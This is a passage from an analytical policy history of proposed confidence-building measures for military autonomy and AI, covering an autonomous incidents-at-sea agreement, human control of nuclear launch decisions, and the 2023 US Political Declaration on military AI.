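The rule also depends on the machines correctly judging whether someone has fired at them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that uncrewed vessels from two navies meet 5,000 times a year, and that in each meeting each vessel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of mistaking something harmless, such as a flare, for gunfire. That makes 10,000 chances a year for a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of at least one wrongful shot in a year is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent, even though both navies are following the rule perfectly. The other vessel, which really has come under fire, would then be entitled to fire back. Horowitz and Scharre identified part of this problem when they wrote that navies already let captains fire in self-defence, but that handing the decision to a machine brings new risks in a crisis.

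States therefore need people who can talk to each other quickly when a rule on shooting fails. Under the proposed agreement, states would share information about planned deployments in disputed areas, and their militaries would consult each other, possibly with a hotline for incidents as they happen. The agreement could be less formal than the 1972 one and need not be legally binding, but the parties would have to write it down so that everyone knew what to expect.

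### An invented encounter, without the agreement and with it

In a hypothetical case, countries A and B both claim a reef. A's uncrewed patrol boat, armed with a machine gun, circles it. At 02:00 a fault cuts the boat's radio link, and it keeps following its program to block any vessel that comes within 500 metres of the reef. At 02:40 B's uncrewed survey vessel arrives, programmed to cross the reef in a straight line and turn only to avoid a collision. A's boat crosses in front of it, B's vessel turns too late, and they collide. A's boat classifies the impact as an attack and fires, disabling the survey vessel.

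Without an agreement, B's duty officers know that their survey vessel has stopped transmitting and that a patrol aircraft has reported bullet holes in it, but they don't know that A has lost contact with its own boat. A's headquarters first hears of the shooting at 05:00, when B's foreign ministry accuses A of an armed attack. A's officials don't want to admit that they have an armed boat they can't control, so they say nothing. B sends a frigate to tow the survey vessel home, and A's boat, still following its program, moves to block the frigate. The frigate's captain, who has about a hundred sailors aboard and sees a boat approaching that has already fired on one vessel, might well sink it.

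Now suppose A and B had an agreement. A told B a week in advance that an armed uncrewed boat would patrol the reef. Both sides have programmed their vessels to keep 500 metres apart, which would probably prevent a collision, but B's vessel has a faulty sensor and the two collide. A's boat holds its fire because, under the agreement, a collision does not count as being fired upon. It is showing a pattern of lights that means it has lost contact with its operators. B's duty officer sees the lights and calls A on the hotline. A's officer explains that the link failed at 02:00 and that the boat will turn for home at 06:00 if it receives no signal.

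B can check this for itself at 06:00, when its radar will show whether the boat turns for home. B risks little by waiting a few hours, so it keeps its frigate ten kilometres away until then. The two navies can argue about the faulty sensor at their next meeting.

The agreement helps less if A meant to attack. A could order its boat to fire, use the hotline to blame a software fault, and send the boat home at 06:00 to make the story more believable. B could not disprove it. A might get away with this once or twice before B stopped believing in malfunctions, and then B would not believe A when a real malfunction occurred.

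### Reasons to break the rules

Horowitz and Scharre themselves raised the strongest historical objection to their proposal, which is that submarines caused prize law to break down in the First World War. A submarine that obeyed the rules had to surface before dealing with a merchant ship, which made it easy to attack. Submarines were very effective when they broke the rules, so navies broke them, and attempts to regulate submarines in the early 20th century failed to change that.

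Uncrewed vessels could face the same choice. A boat that shows lights and broadcasts its position is easier for an enemy to find and sink, so a navy at war is unlikely to do either. Horowitz and Scharre offered no rule that would survive this, but said that the people who write an agreement must study the incentives to break it. They expected the rules to be most useful in peacetime and in the tense period before a war. The 1972 agreement had the same limit, since the American and Soviet navies never had to keep to it while fighting each other.

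According to Shugart, a rival may deliberately provoke an uncrewed system in peacetime because its reaction reveals how its owners programmed it. A navy that does this isn't trying to start a war and may think the risk worth taking. A shoot-second announcement gives rivals another reason to do this, since they would learn something valuable by testing whether the promise is true.

The phrase "levels of autonomy" is also hard to apply because many systems switch between modes, as Toner pointed out to Horowitz and Scharre before they published. A boat may steer itself but ask a human before it uses a weapon, then do both alone if the link fails, so no single label describes it. Even trained operators have misunderstood their own systems, which contributed to accidents such as the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. A foreign sailor would find it much harder to understand a system from a coloured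 light, and would be in most danger after trusting the signal and misreading it. Horowitz and Scharre asked only that states choose clear and unambiguous signals, which is good advice but doesn't remove the problem. The lost-link light in the invented case is easier to interpret because it signals an event, the loss of contact, rather than the kind of machine the boat is.

### The 1998 and 2014 agreements between the United States and China

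The US–China maritime agreement of 1998 gave the two countries a forum for discussing safety at sea. A November 2014 memorandum added rules of behaviour for encounters between their ships and aircraft, and the same year both countries joined a multinational Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. Near misses between their warships were still reported in October 2018 and, in the Taiwan Strait, in June 2023. Shugart counted several close approaches by Chinese warships as violations of the international collision regulations, even though an agreement should have prevented them.

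Rules have not stopped human captains from cutting across each other's bows, so they may not work any better for machines. Horowitz and Scharre replied that an agreement's value depends on its details and on how the parties carry it out. They also saw the existing agreements between the United States and China as a sign that the two countries could cooperate on preventing accidents, and as something to build on. Their best evidence of Chinese interest was a February 2020 article in which Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the People's Liberation Army, called for confidence-building measures with the United States, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

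One colonel writing in the *New York Times* is not much evidence of official policy. Scharre offered slightly more in March 2021, after almost two years of unofficial talks with Chinese military experts. He found that they discussed AI much as Americans did. They doubted that any legally binding measure was wise, but they knew the technology's limits and cared a great deal about keeping it under human control. He attributed this concern for control partly to the political system, since an authoritarian government wants to control closely what its forces do. Toner had attended a mostly Chinese conference in Changsha in 2018, where two or three of the many presentations dealt with stability and made similar suggestions.

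Much of the trouble between American and Chinese ships comes from a disagreement about whose waters they are in, so a Chinese captain who crowds an American destroyer may be doing what his government wants. Rules against accidents can't stop that. They could still help when neither government wants the incident, and autonomous systems may make such incidents more common. A programmed boat will also follow a distance rule every time if its owners want it to, while a young pilot might not.

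### The project of 2023 and 2024

For two years after the report, little detailed work on the idea appeared. In 2023 the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, run by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, gave CNAS $100,000 to examine whether an autonomous incidents agreement was feasible. On its advice a German fund, Zukunft Bewahren, gave another $100,000. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes the workshop that followed in early autumn 2023, just after the Pentagon had announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. One participant said that people had spent more hours on confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems that day than in all the time before it. This was surely an exaggeration, and Founders Pledge, which agreed with it, had paid for part of the work. Still, the remark suggests that little had been done even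 two years after the report.

Shugart and Scharre led a discussion of a draft that went through the existing agreements clause by clause. The 2014 US–China memorandum defines a military vessel by reference to other texts, including Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which a warship has a crew. Read literally, the memorandum seems to leave out uncrewed vessels. The older Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and Moscow has a similar gap. On 14 March 2023, a Russian fighter dumped fuel on an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, flew in front of it and struck it, causing its loss. Shugart wrote in *Uncrewed but Confident* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that this would have broken the agreement if the aircraft had carried a crew. In work published by CNAS, he argued that such measures can't stop a state that wants a confrontation, and he did not claim that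 a wider agreement would have saved the drone.

His final report, published in March 2024, changed the 2021 idea to cover all uncrewed vessels and aircraft, whether they steered themselves or had a pilot on shore, because the difference lies in software that other navies cannot see. This removes the need to argue about levels of autonomy, since the rules would depend only on whether anyone is aboard, which an observer can often tell by looking.

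Shugart also distinguished what a rival navy could check from what it couldn't. It can observe a vessel's position, speed, markings and lights, often its weapons, and whether it behaves properly in routine encounters. It can also compare the position a vessel broadcasts with its own radar data. It can't readily tell who owns or operates the vessel, how many others are nearby, or how the vessel will respond to an attack.

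The last item is a problem for the shoot-second posture. Horowitz and Scharre were right that outward behaviour is observable, but the behaviour that matters most here appears only when somebody shoots. Even after watching a rival's boats hold their fire in many encounters, a navy cannot know what they will do in the next one, because a commander may have changed the program overnight. A cautious opponent will take the threat to return fire seriously without checking it. The promise not to fire first does need checking, and an opponent can judge it only from the past record and its own estimate of the other side's interests.

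Shugart proposed that the United States first declare rules for its own uncrewed systems, together with allies such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines, and reserve the right to suspend those rules. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, he wanted this even if China refused to join. Small amendments to the US–China arrangements would follow, and then a fuller agreement. That agreement would set radio frequencies on which a crewed ship could reach an uncrewed one, and the parties would promise not to blind each other's navigation and collision sensors. He also suggested a signal for loss of control. He preferred to add to rules that sailors and pilots already knew. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization was planning voluntary guidance on autonomous ships for 2025 and binding rules for 2028.

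Chinese attitudes to verification could still hinder an agreement. Shugart relied on research suggesting that Beijing thinks inspection favors the stronger party and wants trust to come before verification, whereas Western governments usually hope that verification will produce trust. Rules that each side can check with its own radar and cameras avoid some of this dispute because neither side has to let inspectors aboard.

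The workshop also tested the ideas in a game run by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution. It was set in 2030, with Chinese live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands and American forces arriving to support the Philippines. Each group of players had different measures in place before the crisis. Shugart concluded that in a full crisis one or both sides might drop the measures, because uncrewed systems are useful as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. A government that feels it must respond can shoot down a drone without killing anyone, and a rule protecting drones would take away that option. An exercise among experts in Washington is weak evidence of what Chinese commanders would do, but the reasoning is plausible, and Iran's shooting down of the American drone in 2019 didn't lead to a war. Some incidents involving uncrewed systems may therefore be safer than the alternatives,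 a possibility the 2021 report did not discuss.

### Horowitz's version in 2026

Horowitz returned to the proposal in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, published in spring 2026. Between 2022 and 2024 he had been a deputy assistant secretary of defence, responsible for policy on emerging capabilities. His new version was more modest and did not mention shooting second. The agreement would mainly be a forum in which states told each other about the AI-enabled systems they had deployed, and it could build on existing US–China talks about maritime incidents. He thought the 1972 agreement had only slightly reduced the risk of accidental conflict.

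Horowitz gave a clearer reason for notification than the 2021 report had. When a software fault makes a machine do something alarming, its owners find it hard to convince anyone that it was a fault, because outsiders can't see the error and a government would say the same thing if it were lying. A state that had described the system beforehand and reported earlier malfunctions honestly would have a better chance of being believed. He thought this would work best in peacetime and accepted that some doubt about a system's autonomy would always remain.

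The old worry about helping a rival had grown. Even an informal agreement might require states to reveal something about their capabilities or help an adversary make its systems more reliable, and Horowitz expected the United States to be especially cautious because of fears that China would overtake it in AI. Five years after he and Scharre first described the agreement, and after two years in a Pentagon office that dealt with such questions, he still described it as something countries might negotiate.

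## Human control over nuclear launch decisions, from proposal to official policy, 2018 to 2022

The autonomous incidents agreement remained a proposal, but another idea in the same CNAS report became official policy in less than two years. By the end of October 2022, the United States had publicly promised to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, and had made a similar promise jointly with Britain and France. The think tanks' influence on this policy is less clear, because American officers already thought humans should stay involved.

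### Where automation enters

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, found automation at nearly every stage between detecting an attack and striking back. A nuclear force must always fire on a valid order and never without one. These demands conflict. Software that speeds an order to the missile silos also removes steps at which somebody might notice a mistake. Scott Sagan, who studied nuclear accidents, thought it effectively impossible to meet both demands.

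In early-warning systems, software alerts human operators when satellite or radar data appear to show a missile. Better software might catch more false alarms. But nobody has data on the run-up to a nuclear first strike, which hampers both learning algorithms and programmers who write rules. A country preparing to retaliate quickly may also look just like one preparing to strike first.

Software that advises leaders can make a nuclear crisis worse even when humans make every decision, as a KGB program called VRYAN did. The program, whose name was a Soviet acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack", was designed to compare Soviet and American strength and show leaders when only a pre-emptive strike would stop the United States from pulling decisively ahead. Intelligence officers tended to supply data that matched what the leadership already feared, and the program turned those fears into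 figures. Many Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, which may have made them trust the figures more. The fear peaked in 1983, when Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it suspected that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for an attack.

From 1968 the American Strategic Air Command had an automated system for sending launch orders. A person had to start it, but it could then deliver the orders even if an attack destroyed the command centres. The Soviet Union had an automated broadcast network for the same purpose.

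Nuclear missiles steer themselves after launch, and automated systems also set their targets. After the Cold War, the United States and Russia stopped aiming their missiles at each other day to day, but each could reportedly re-aim its whole arsenal in about ten seconds. Russian missiles reportedly return to their wartime targets if someone launches them without a flight plan, so an accidental launch could still hit an American city.

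### Stanislav Petrov, 1983

In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported with its highest level of confidence that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the watch officer responsible for alerting the leadership, later said that he had "a funny feeling in my gut" and put the odds of a real attack at about even. He correctly reported the warning as a malfunction.

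This case is the best-known argument for keeping people involved in launch decisions, but its outcome depended heavily on who was on duty. Another officer who thought the odds of a real attack were even might well have reported the warning to his superiors. Horowitz and colleagues suggest the modest improvement of displaying only what the satellite had measured, in this case a flash. The officer would need longer to interpret the reading, but he would draw the conclusion himself.

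In the opening stages of the 2003 Iraq War, US Army crews operating Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. Both crews were "in the loop", meaning they had to approve any launch, but they relied on an automated system that was wrong. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot crews. A rule that a human must approve a nuclear launch has the same weakness, although it does prevent a malfunction from starting a war directly.

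### Perimeter and the dispute about it

The Soviet Union built Perimeter so that it could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. Horowitz and colleagues describe the system mainly from interviews that former Soviet officials gave in the early 1990s. Commanders would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors then monitored for the light, radiation, seismic shock and pressure of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set period of between about 15 minutes and an hour, launch authority passed to duty officers in an underground bunker. Those officers would launch rockets that flew over the country and transmitted launch codes to the missiles in their silos.

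The former officials disagreed about whether this system ever entered service. Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov said that the Soviet Union had investigated and possibly developed a "dead hand" system but had not deployed it. Varfolomei Korobushin and Vitalii Kataev said that Perimeter was active, but their accounts are ambiguous about how much of it was automatic. The two sides may not contradict each other, since the denials could refer to a fully automatic version with no officers in the bunker. Horowitz's two accounts also differ on a detail that determines whether a human could still have stopped the retaliation. In the 2019 paper, the duty officers launch the rockets that pass on the order, while in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* the system launches them itself.

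Former officers said that Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to guarantee retaliation, was intended to influence the country's own leaders. A Soviet leader who received an unclear warning would feel pressure to launch before the missiles were destroyed. If he knew that retaliation would follow even after his death, he could wait to see whether the attack was real. This would explain why Moscow told the Americans nothing about Perimeter, even though a secret system can't deter an enemy.

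### The two CNAS measures

Horowitz and Scharre had several earlier studies to build on in their 2021 CNAS report. Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* in 2018, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* in June 2020. Lora Saalman, one of the SIPRI study's five authors, reviewed the CNAS report before publication.

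The stricter-sounding of the two CNAS measures would have nuclear powers agree to keep "positive human control" over every launch decision, so that no weapon could be used unless a person chose to use it. This would rule out a dead hand or any other automatic trigger. States could adopt the measure through anything from an informal statement by a general to a treaty with inspections. It would also give them something to discuss with newer nuclear powers, whose launch procedures outsiders know little about. However, the measure doesn't specify which person must decide. Perimeter might have satisfied it if the duty officers in the bunker really had the last word, even though the system moved the decision from the country's leaders to a few officers underground.

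The other measure would prohibit uncrewed submarines, fighters and bombers from carrying nuclear weapons. It would cover only craft meant to return, so missiles, bombs and torpedoes, which are used once and have never had crews, would be exempt. A bomber crew can physically prevent a launch if the software fails or someone hacks the radio link, a safeguard that an uncrewed bomber lacks. Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed a nuclear-armed uncrewed craft of this kind, and they thought it would be easier to give up something nobody had yet. A state could also change its mind later.

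Some governments might still want uncrewed nuclear-armed craft because they can stay aloft or hidden at sea for longer than a crew can bear, which makes them harder to destroy in a surprise attack. The 2019 paper adds that a regime afraid of a coup might prefer weapons that a few trusted people can control without relying on officers. Russian military officials had raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber, and CNAS also mentions Poseidon, under the name Status-6. But Poseidon is usually described as a giant torpedo, so the prohibition would probably not have covered the one weapon of this kind that a state was known to be building.

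### The case for a dead hand

People in the United States as well as Russia saw advantages in automatic retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes a 2019 article in which Lowther and McGiffin wrote that the United States might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then headed the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, rejected the idea in September 2019. He said that nobody supported military AI more strongly than he did, but that a nuclear launch was "the ultimate human decision".

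Horowitz and Scharre took the argument for a dead hand seriously. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, called second-strike capability. A state that fears decapitation, an attack that kills its leaders before they can give orders, can't be sure it could retaliate. A dead hand, which would retaliate automatically, would restore that assurance and might make the state less likely to launch on a false alarm. Banning these systems could therefore make such a state more dangerous.

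Suppose, for illustration, that a country has one serious false alarm every ten years, and that its leaders, afraid of losing their weapons, would launch in one alarm out of 100. The risk of accidental nuclear war is then 1 in 1,000 each year. If a dead hand reassured the leaders enough that they would launch in only one alarm out of 1,000, the risk would fall to 1 in 10,000. The country would be safer overall only if the dead hand's own chance of firing by mistake were below 9 in 10,000 a year. To be 95 per cent confident of that from experience alone, its owners would need more than 3,000 years of operation without a mistaken launch. Switching the system on only in a crisis, as the Soviets reportedly intended, would reduce the danger but also provide even less experience.

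Another problem with a dead hand meant to frighten an enemy is that the government can't easily prove it has given up control, because automation is software. Horowitz and colleagues illustrate this with the game of chicken, in which a driver who tears out the steering wheel can win by throwing it out of the window where the other driver sees it.

According to the 2019 paper, how much automation a country will risk depends largely on its confidence in its second strike. Americans who trust their submarines and silos have little to gain from a "dead hand" that retaliates automatically. Chinese officials, according to Saalman's research, worry more about missing a sudden attack than about a false alarm. By this reasoning, the countries most tempted by risky automation are also the least likely to give it up.

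CNAS acknowledged that such countries might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. It argued that cheating would do the other side little harm, because most states would sign only if the pledge already matched how they made launch decisions. The United States, for example, wants human control for its own reasons and would keep it whatever Russia did. This is a convincing answer to the worry about cheating. A secret Russian dead hand would be dangerous because it might malfunction, and it would be just as dangerous if the United States had never signed anything. But a pledge that states sign only when they already comply will change little behaviour. At most it can reassure others and make it awkward for a later government to change course.

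### The Commission's recommendation, March 2021

The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) made the proposal official advice to Congress and the White House in its final report. In the chapter *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission asked the government to affirm publicly "existing U.S. policy that only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". It wanted the statement included in the next Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's periodic account of its nuclear strategy, and it wanted Washington to press Russia and China for the same commitment. In a footnote, however, it supported using AI in early warning, including to check sensors against one another and weed out false detections.

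The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify such pledges but compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which countries would have less reason to build dangerous launch systems if they were confident that others weren't building them. The comparison isn't quite right, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so confidence in the other side doesn't help. The commissioners were describing something closer to an assurance game, in which each side prefers restraint as long as the other shows it too. It is also doubtful that states build dead hands because their rivals have them. By the former officers' account, the Soviet Union wanted Perimeter because it feared an American first strike, and an American promise to keep humans in charge of launches would not have removed that fear. The commissioners acknowledged that a pledge might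 also fail to sway leaders who trusted machines more than people to carry out a launch order.

NSCAI's other recommendations on military AI also leaned towards confidence-building. It wanted AI discussed in the existing US–Russia Strategic Security Dialogue and in an equivalent forum with China, which had resisted one for nearly a decade. The commissioners thought Chinese experts' participation in several Track II dialogues over the previous year might signal interest in official talks. They also wanted allies to agree on standards for developing and testing autonomous weapons, and research on how to verify future agreements and keep such weapons from spreading. But they opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons and judged the Pentagon's existing procedures good enough to make its own systems safe and lawful.

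The AI commission opposed a ban on autonomous weapons partly because "commitments from states such as Russia or China likely would be empty ones" (quoted in Klare 2021, *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*). Yet it sought a commitment from the same two governments to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions. These positions are compatible only if cheating matters less in the nuclear case, as Horowitz and Scharre had argued. A country might win battles with banned autonomous weapons it had fielded secretly, but secretly automating its nuclear launch would gain it nothing unless it were attacked.

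Several groups could claim some credit for the recommendation. Klare reports that on 24 November 2020, at an event organised by the Arms Control Association, arms control experts told Commission representatives that humans must keep control of all nuclear decisions. They also wanted automatic "tripwires" in command systems to block escalation without human approval. Klare writes that the Commission adopted all their recommendations "in one form or another", but he was writing in the association's own journal. Horowitz and Scharre also advised the Commission, but it released a draft at the beginning of January 2021 and their CNAS report came out on 12 January, so the published report is unlikely to have shaped the draft. The commissioners described human control as existing policy and cited a 2020 Pentagon handbook under which a nuclear launch requires the president's explicit authorisation.

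### The three-power paper and the Nuclear Posture Review, 2022

In a working paper dated 29 July 2022, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. They described this as consistent with "long-standing policy" and listed it among nine practices for reducing nuclear risk. They submitted the paper to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference, which met in New York that August. They also said they were ready to help set up secure communication links among the capitals of the nuclear-weapon states, an extension of the 1963 hotline idea.

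The three governments offered these practices for the whole conference to endorse. Russia and China did not co-write the paper, and its first paragraph condemned Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which probably made it harder for Moscow to adopt the rest.

The United States repeated the promise on its own in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022). The unclassified version came out on 27 October, according to the Congressional Research Service (2022). In it, the Pentagon committed to "maintain a human 'in the loop' for all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. About nineteen months earlier, the Commission had asked for the review to include this commitment.

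The Pentagon's wording went further than the Commission's, which asked only that humans authorise the use of nuclear weapons and would still allow a country to automate every step before the president's decision. "Informing" also covers warning, which was Petrov's job, and "executing" covers the transmission of orders. By naming the president, the Pentagon also excluded a Perimeter-style transfer of authority to duty officers that he had not approved. But it did not define "critical" or explain what a human in the loop must be able to do, so an officer who simply accepts what the screen shows might satisfy the requirement. Neither the three-power promise nor the American one mentions AI.

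The two 2022 texts share the phrase "for all actions critical to informing and executing", so they probably have a common origin among government drafters. Neither cites a source outside government. Horowitz moved to the Pentagon that year and may have contributed to the sentence, but the move doesn't show that he did. The Commission's report is the clearest documented link between outside advice and the Review. The Review did what the report requested, but there is no record of why officials agreed.

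The case that American officials already favored human control is stronger. CNAS had itself collected statements by American officers, including Shanahan's, as signs that limits on nuclear automation could win support. In a 2013 report the Air Force doubted that it would consider drones for nuclear strikes even if safeguards made them technically feasible. Horowitz and Scharre noted that the officers might have had bureaucratic reasons for these views, and bomber pilots have an interest in bombers that need pilots. The policy also suited American nuclear strategy, so the government gave up very little by promising human control. The Department of Defense explained in the Review that it did not rely on launching under attack because its forces could survive a first strike, so a president would usually have time to deliberate.

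Proposals from outside government probably helped turn the Pentagon's internal practice of keeping a human in the loop for nuclear launch decisions into a public promise. The promise is still useful, because a practice can't reassure other governments if they don't know about it. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, however, presented the human in the loop as a safeguard against accidents. It listed "confidence- and security-building measures" separately in the next paragraph, naming the practice of aiming missiles at the open ocean and the decision to put only one warhead on each land-based missile. The State Department put nearly the same wording about human control into the Political Declaration of February 2023, and China's leader agreed to the general principle with President Biden in November 2024.

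Neither the Commission's recommendations nor the practices in the three-power paper included the proposal on uncrewed platforms. The Pentagon's promise concerned human actions, not types of aircraft, so an uncrewed bomber flown by an officer on the ground could comply with it. In 2016 General Robin Rand, then in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles, said the Air Force was "planning on" a crewed aircraft for the new B-21 bomber and that he liked having a man in the loop. This was a preference about one aircraft, which the Air Force could change without breaking a promise.

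## The 2023 Political Declaration: how it was made, what it said and what was removed

The State Department issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023. Most of its content came from rules the Pentagon had already written for its own forces, including a directive on autonomous weapons that it had revised three weeks earlier. Michael Horowitz, who had drawn up the CNAS list of confidence-building measures with Paul Scharre, was in charge of that revision.

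### The Pentagon's rules before the Declaration

Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, signed Directive 3000.09 on 21 November 2012. Scharre, then at the Pentagon, had led the group that drafted it. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The Federation of American Scientists reported when it came out that it aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The directive listed coding errors, lost communications, enemy hacking and misunderstandings between operators and machines among the possible causes. In 2021, CNAS warned about much the same accidents.

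The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force, a looser standard than the one the Pentagon adopted for nuclear decisions in October 2022. It doesn't ban any weapon. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the directive doesn't require a human in the loop either.

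The main safeguard is a senior review, in which several under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before development starts and again before it is fielded. Some weapons are exempt, such as those that protect a base from many missiles at once.

Horowitz became the first director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office in April 2022. He later explained the revision in a public interview, transcribed in CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024). He said people outside the department thought it might be "building killer robots in the basement", while some inside thought the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. Foreign governments could probably misread the policy too, since some American officials had.

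He also wanted the directive to reflect newer policies on AI, as he told Breaking Defense (2022) that May. The most important of these was a set of five principles. The Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Pentagon, proposed them in 2019, and the department adopted them in February 2020. The principles are that military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable:

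- **Responsible:** people use judgment and care, and remain answerable for what AI systems do.
- **Equitable:** the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **Traceable:** the relevant staff understand the technology and can audit its methods, data and design.
- **Reliable:** each system has defined uses, and the department tests it within them.
- **Governable:** people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

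The revised directive of 25 January 2023 applied these principles to autonomous weapons that use AI. It also set up a working group to prepare the papers for senior reviewers, who still make the decision. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, created the year before, would help turn the principles into requirements engineers could test. In Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023), Horowitz called the revision "not a major policy change".

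Still, he said he wanted people both inside and outside the Pentagon to understand the directive. The revision had some of the value of a confidence-building measure, because another government could now learn which officials had to approve an autonomous weapon and at what stage. It couldn't see a particular review, though, or find out whether a given weapon had been through one.

### The launch at The Hague

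The Netherlands and South Korea organised the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) at The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023. On the second day Bonnie Jenkins, the US under secretary of state for arms control and international security, presented the American Declaration and invited all states to join. The announcement surprised some participants, according to Gizmodo's *The U.S. released a vague, toothless 12-point political declaration on military AI* (2023). The summit had a separate, short "call to action", which the United States and China both endorsed.

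Jenkins described the American approach as "responsible speed", meaning that armed forces should take up AI's benefits while behaving safely and lawfully. This fits Washington's earlier position in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes how the United States opposed a binding treaty there and preferred statements about how existing law applies. In 2021 the United States recommended a non-binding code of conduct for autonomous weapons. The Declaration was also non-binding, but it covered all military uses of AI.

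At first no other government publicly endorsed the declaration. In April, CNAS's *Making Unilateral Norms for Military AI Multilateral* (2023) described it as a unilateral statement that the United States and its closest allies could turn into a shared one. In August a State Department official still described it as a future "launch pad" for talks among endorsing states. On 1 November Vice President Kamala Harris announced the first group of those states, and the United States released the revised text that month.

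### Who wrote it

The University of Pennsylvania, where Horowitz is a professor, credits the Declaration to him alone in Penn Global's *Rules of Engagement*, which describes him as a deputy assistant secretary of defence when he wrote it. He didn't get that post until July 2023, when the Pentagon merged his office with another, according to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Perry World House Director Michael Horowitz to serve* (2023). In February he was still directing the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office.

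In the January 2024 interview, Horowitz himself claimed less, calling the Declaration "a collaboration" across the US government. The State Department's arms control bureau issued it, and a slide presentation from the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy lists his merged office as the Defense Department's lead.

The best first-hand account is Steene and Jenks (2023), *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Shawn Steene, the Pentagon's senior adviser on autonomous weapons policy, helped to develop the Declaration, but Chris Jenks, a legal adviser to the US Army, did not. They credit civilian and military staff in both departments, along with allies and partners. Horowitz therefore seems to have led one department's share of the work, a substantial role but well short of sole authorship.

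Lauren Kahn, his co-author on the 2020 *Orbis* article, also worked in his office, on assignment from CSET. CSET's page on her uses the name the office received in July 2023, so she may have arrived after the first version came out. Her author biography at LLRX says she worked with outside partners on national and international norms for AI and autonomy. That could easily have included the November revision, but the biography doesn't mention it.

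Scharre was at CNAS throughout. He had moved there from the Pentagon, and Horowitz moved in the opposite direction, so each worked on both the directive and the proposals. This makes influence hard to trace. When a government text resembles a CNAS report, the think tank may have persuaded the government, or the report may describe policies its writers already knew from working in government.

### The ten measures of November 2023

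The revised text contains ten measures that states should implement. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), part of an online collection of AI policy documents, reproduces them in full, and Steene and Jenks letter them A to J:

- **A.** Military organisations adopt the Declaration's principles and put them into practice.
- **B.** States take appropriate steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of military AI within international law. They also consider how AI could help protect civilians.
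- **C.** Senior officials oversee the development and deployment of AI with high-consequence applications, including weapons.
- **D.** States take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias.
- **E.** The relevant personnel exercise appropriate care in developing, deploying and using AI.
- **F.** Defence personnel can understand and audit the methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation behind a system.
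- **G.** People who use a system, or approve its use, have enough training to know its limits, make sound judgments and resist automation bias.
- **H.** Each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and its designers build it for them.
- **I.** States test systems rigorously within those uses and throughout their service life. If a system keeps learning, they check that its safety features haven't degraded.
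- **J.** States put safeguards in place against failure, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

The measures apply to more than weapons. Steene and Jenks explain that "military AI capabilities" also include software for intelligence, payroll, recruitment and promotion. They use promotions to show why measure D covers only unintended bias. An army short of air defence officers or linguists might deliberately build a preference for them into its promotion software, and the Declaration leaves it free to do so. Measure D also calls on states to minimise bias rather than eliminate it, because no state could eliminate it entirely.

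One example given for measure J is a space rocket with automatic equipment that monitors the flight and destroys the rocket if it goes wrong, reacting faster than a human controller could. Autonomous systems can therefore provide safeguards as well as need them, which is a reason for the Declaration not to require a human at every step.

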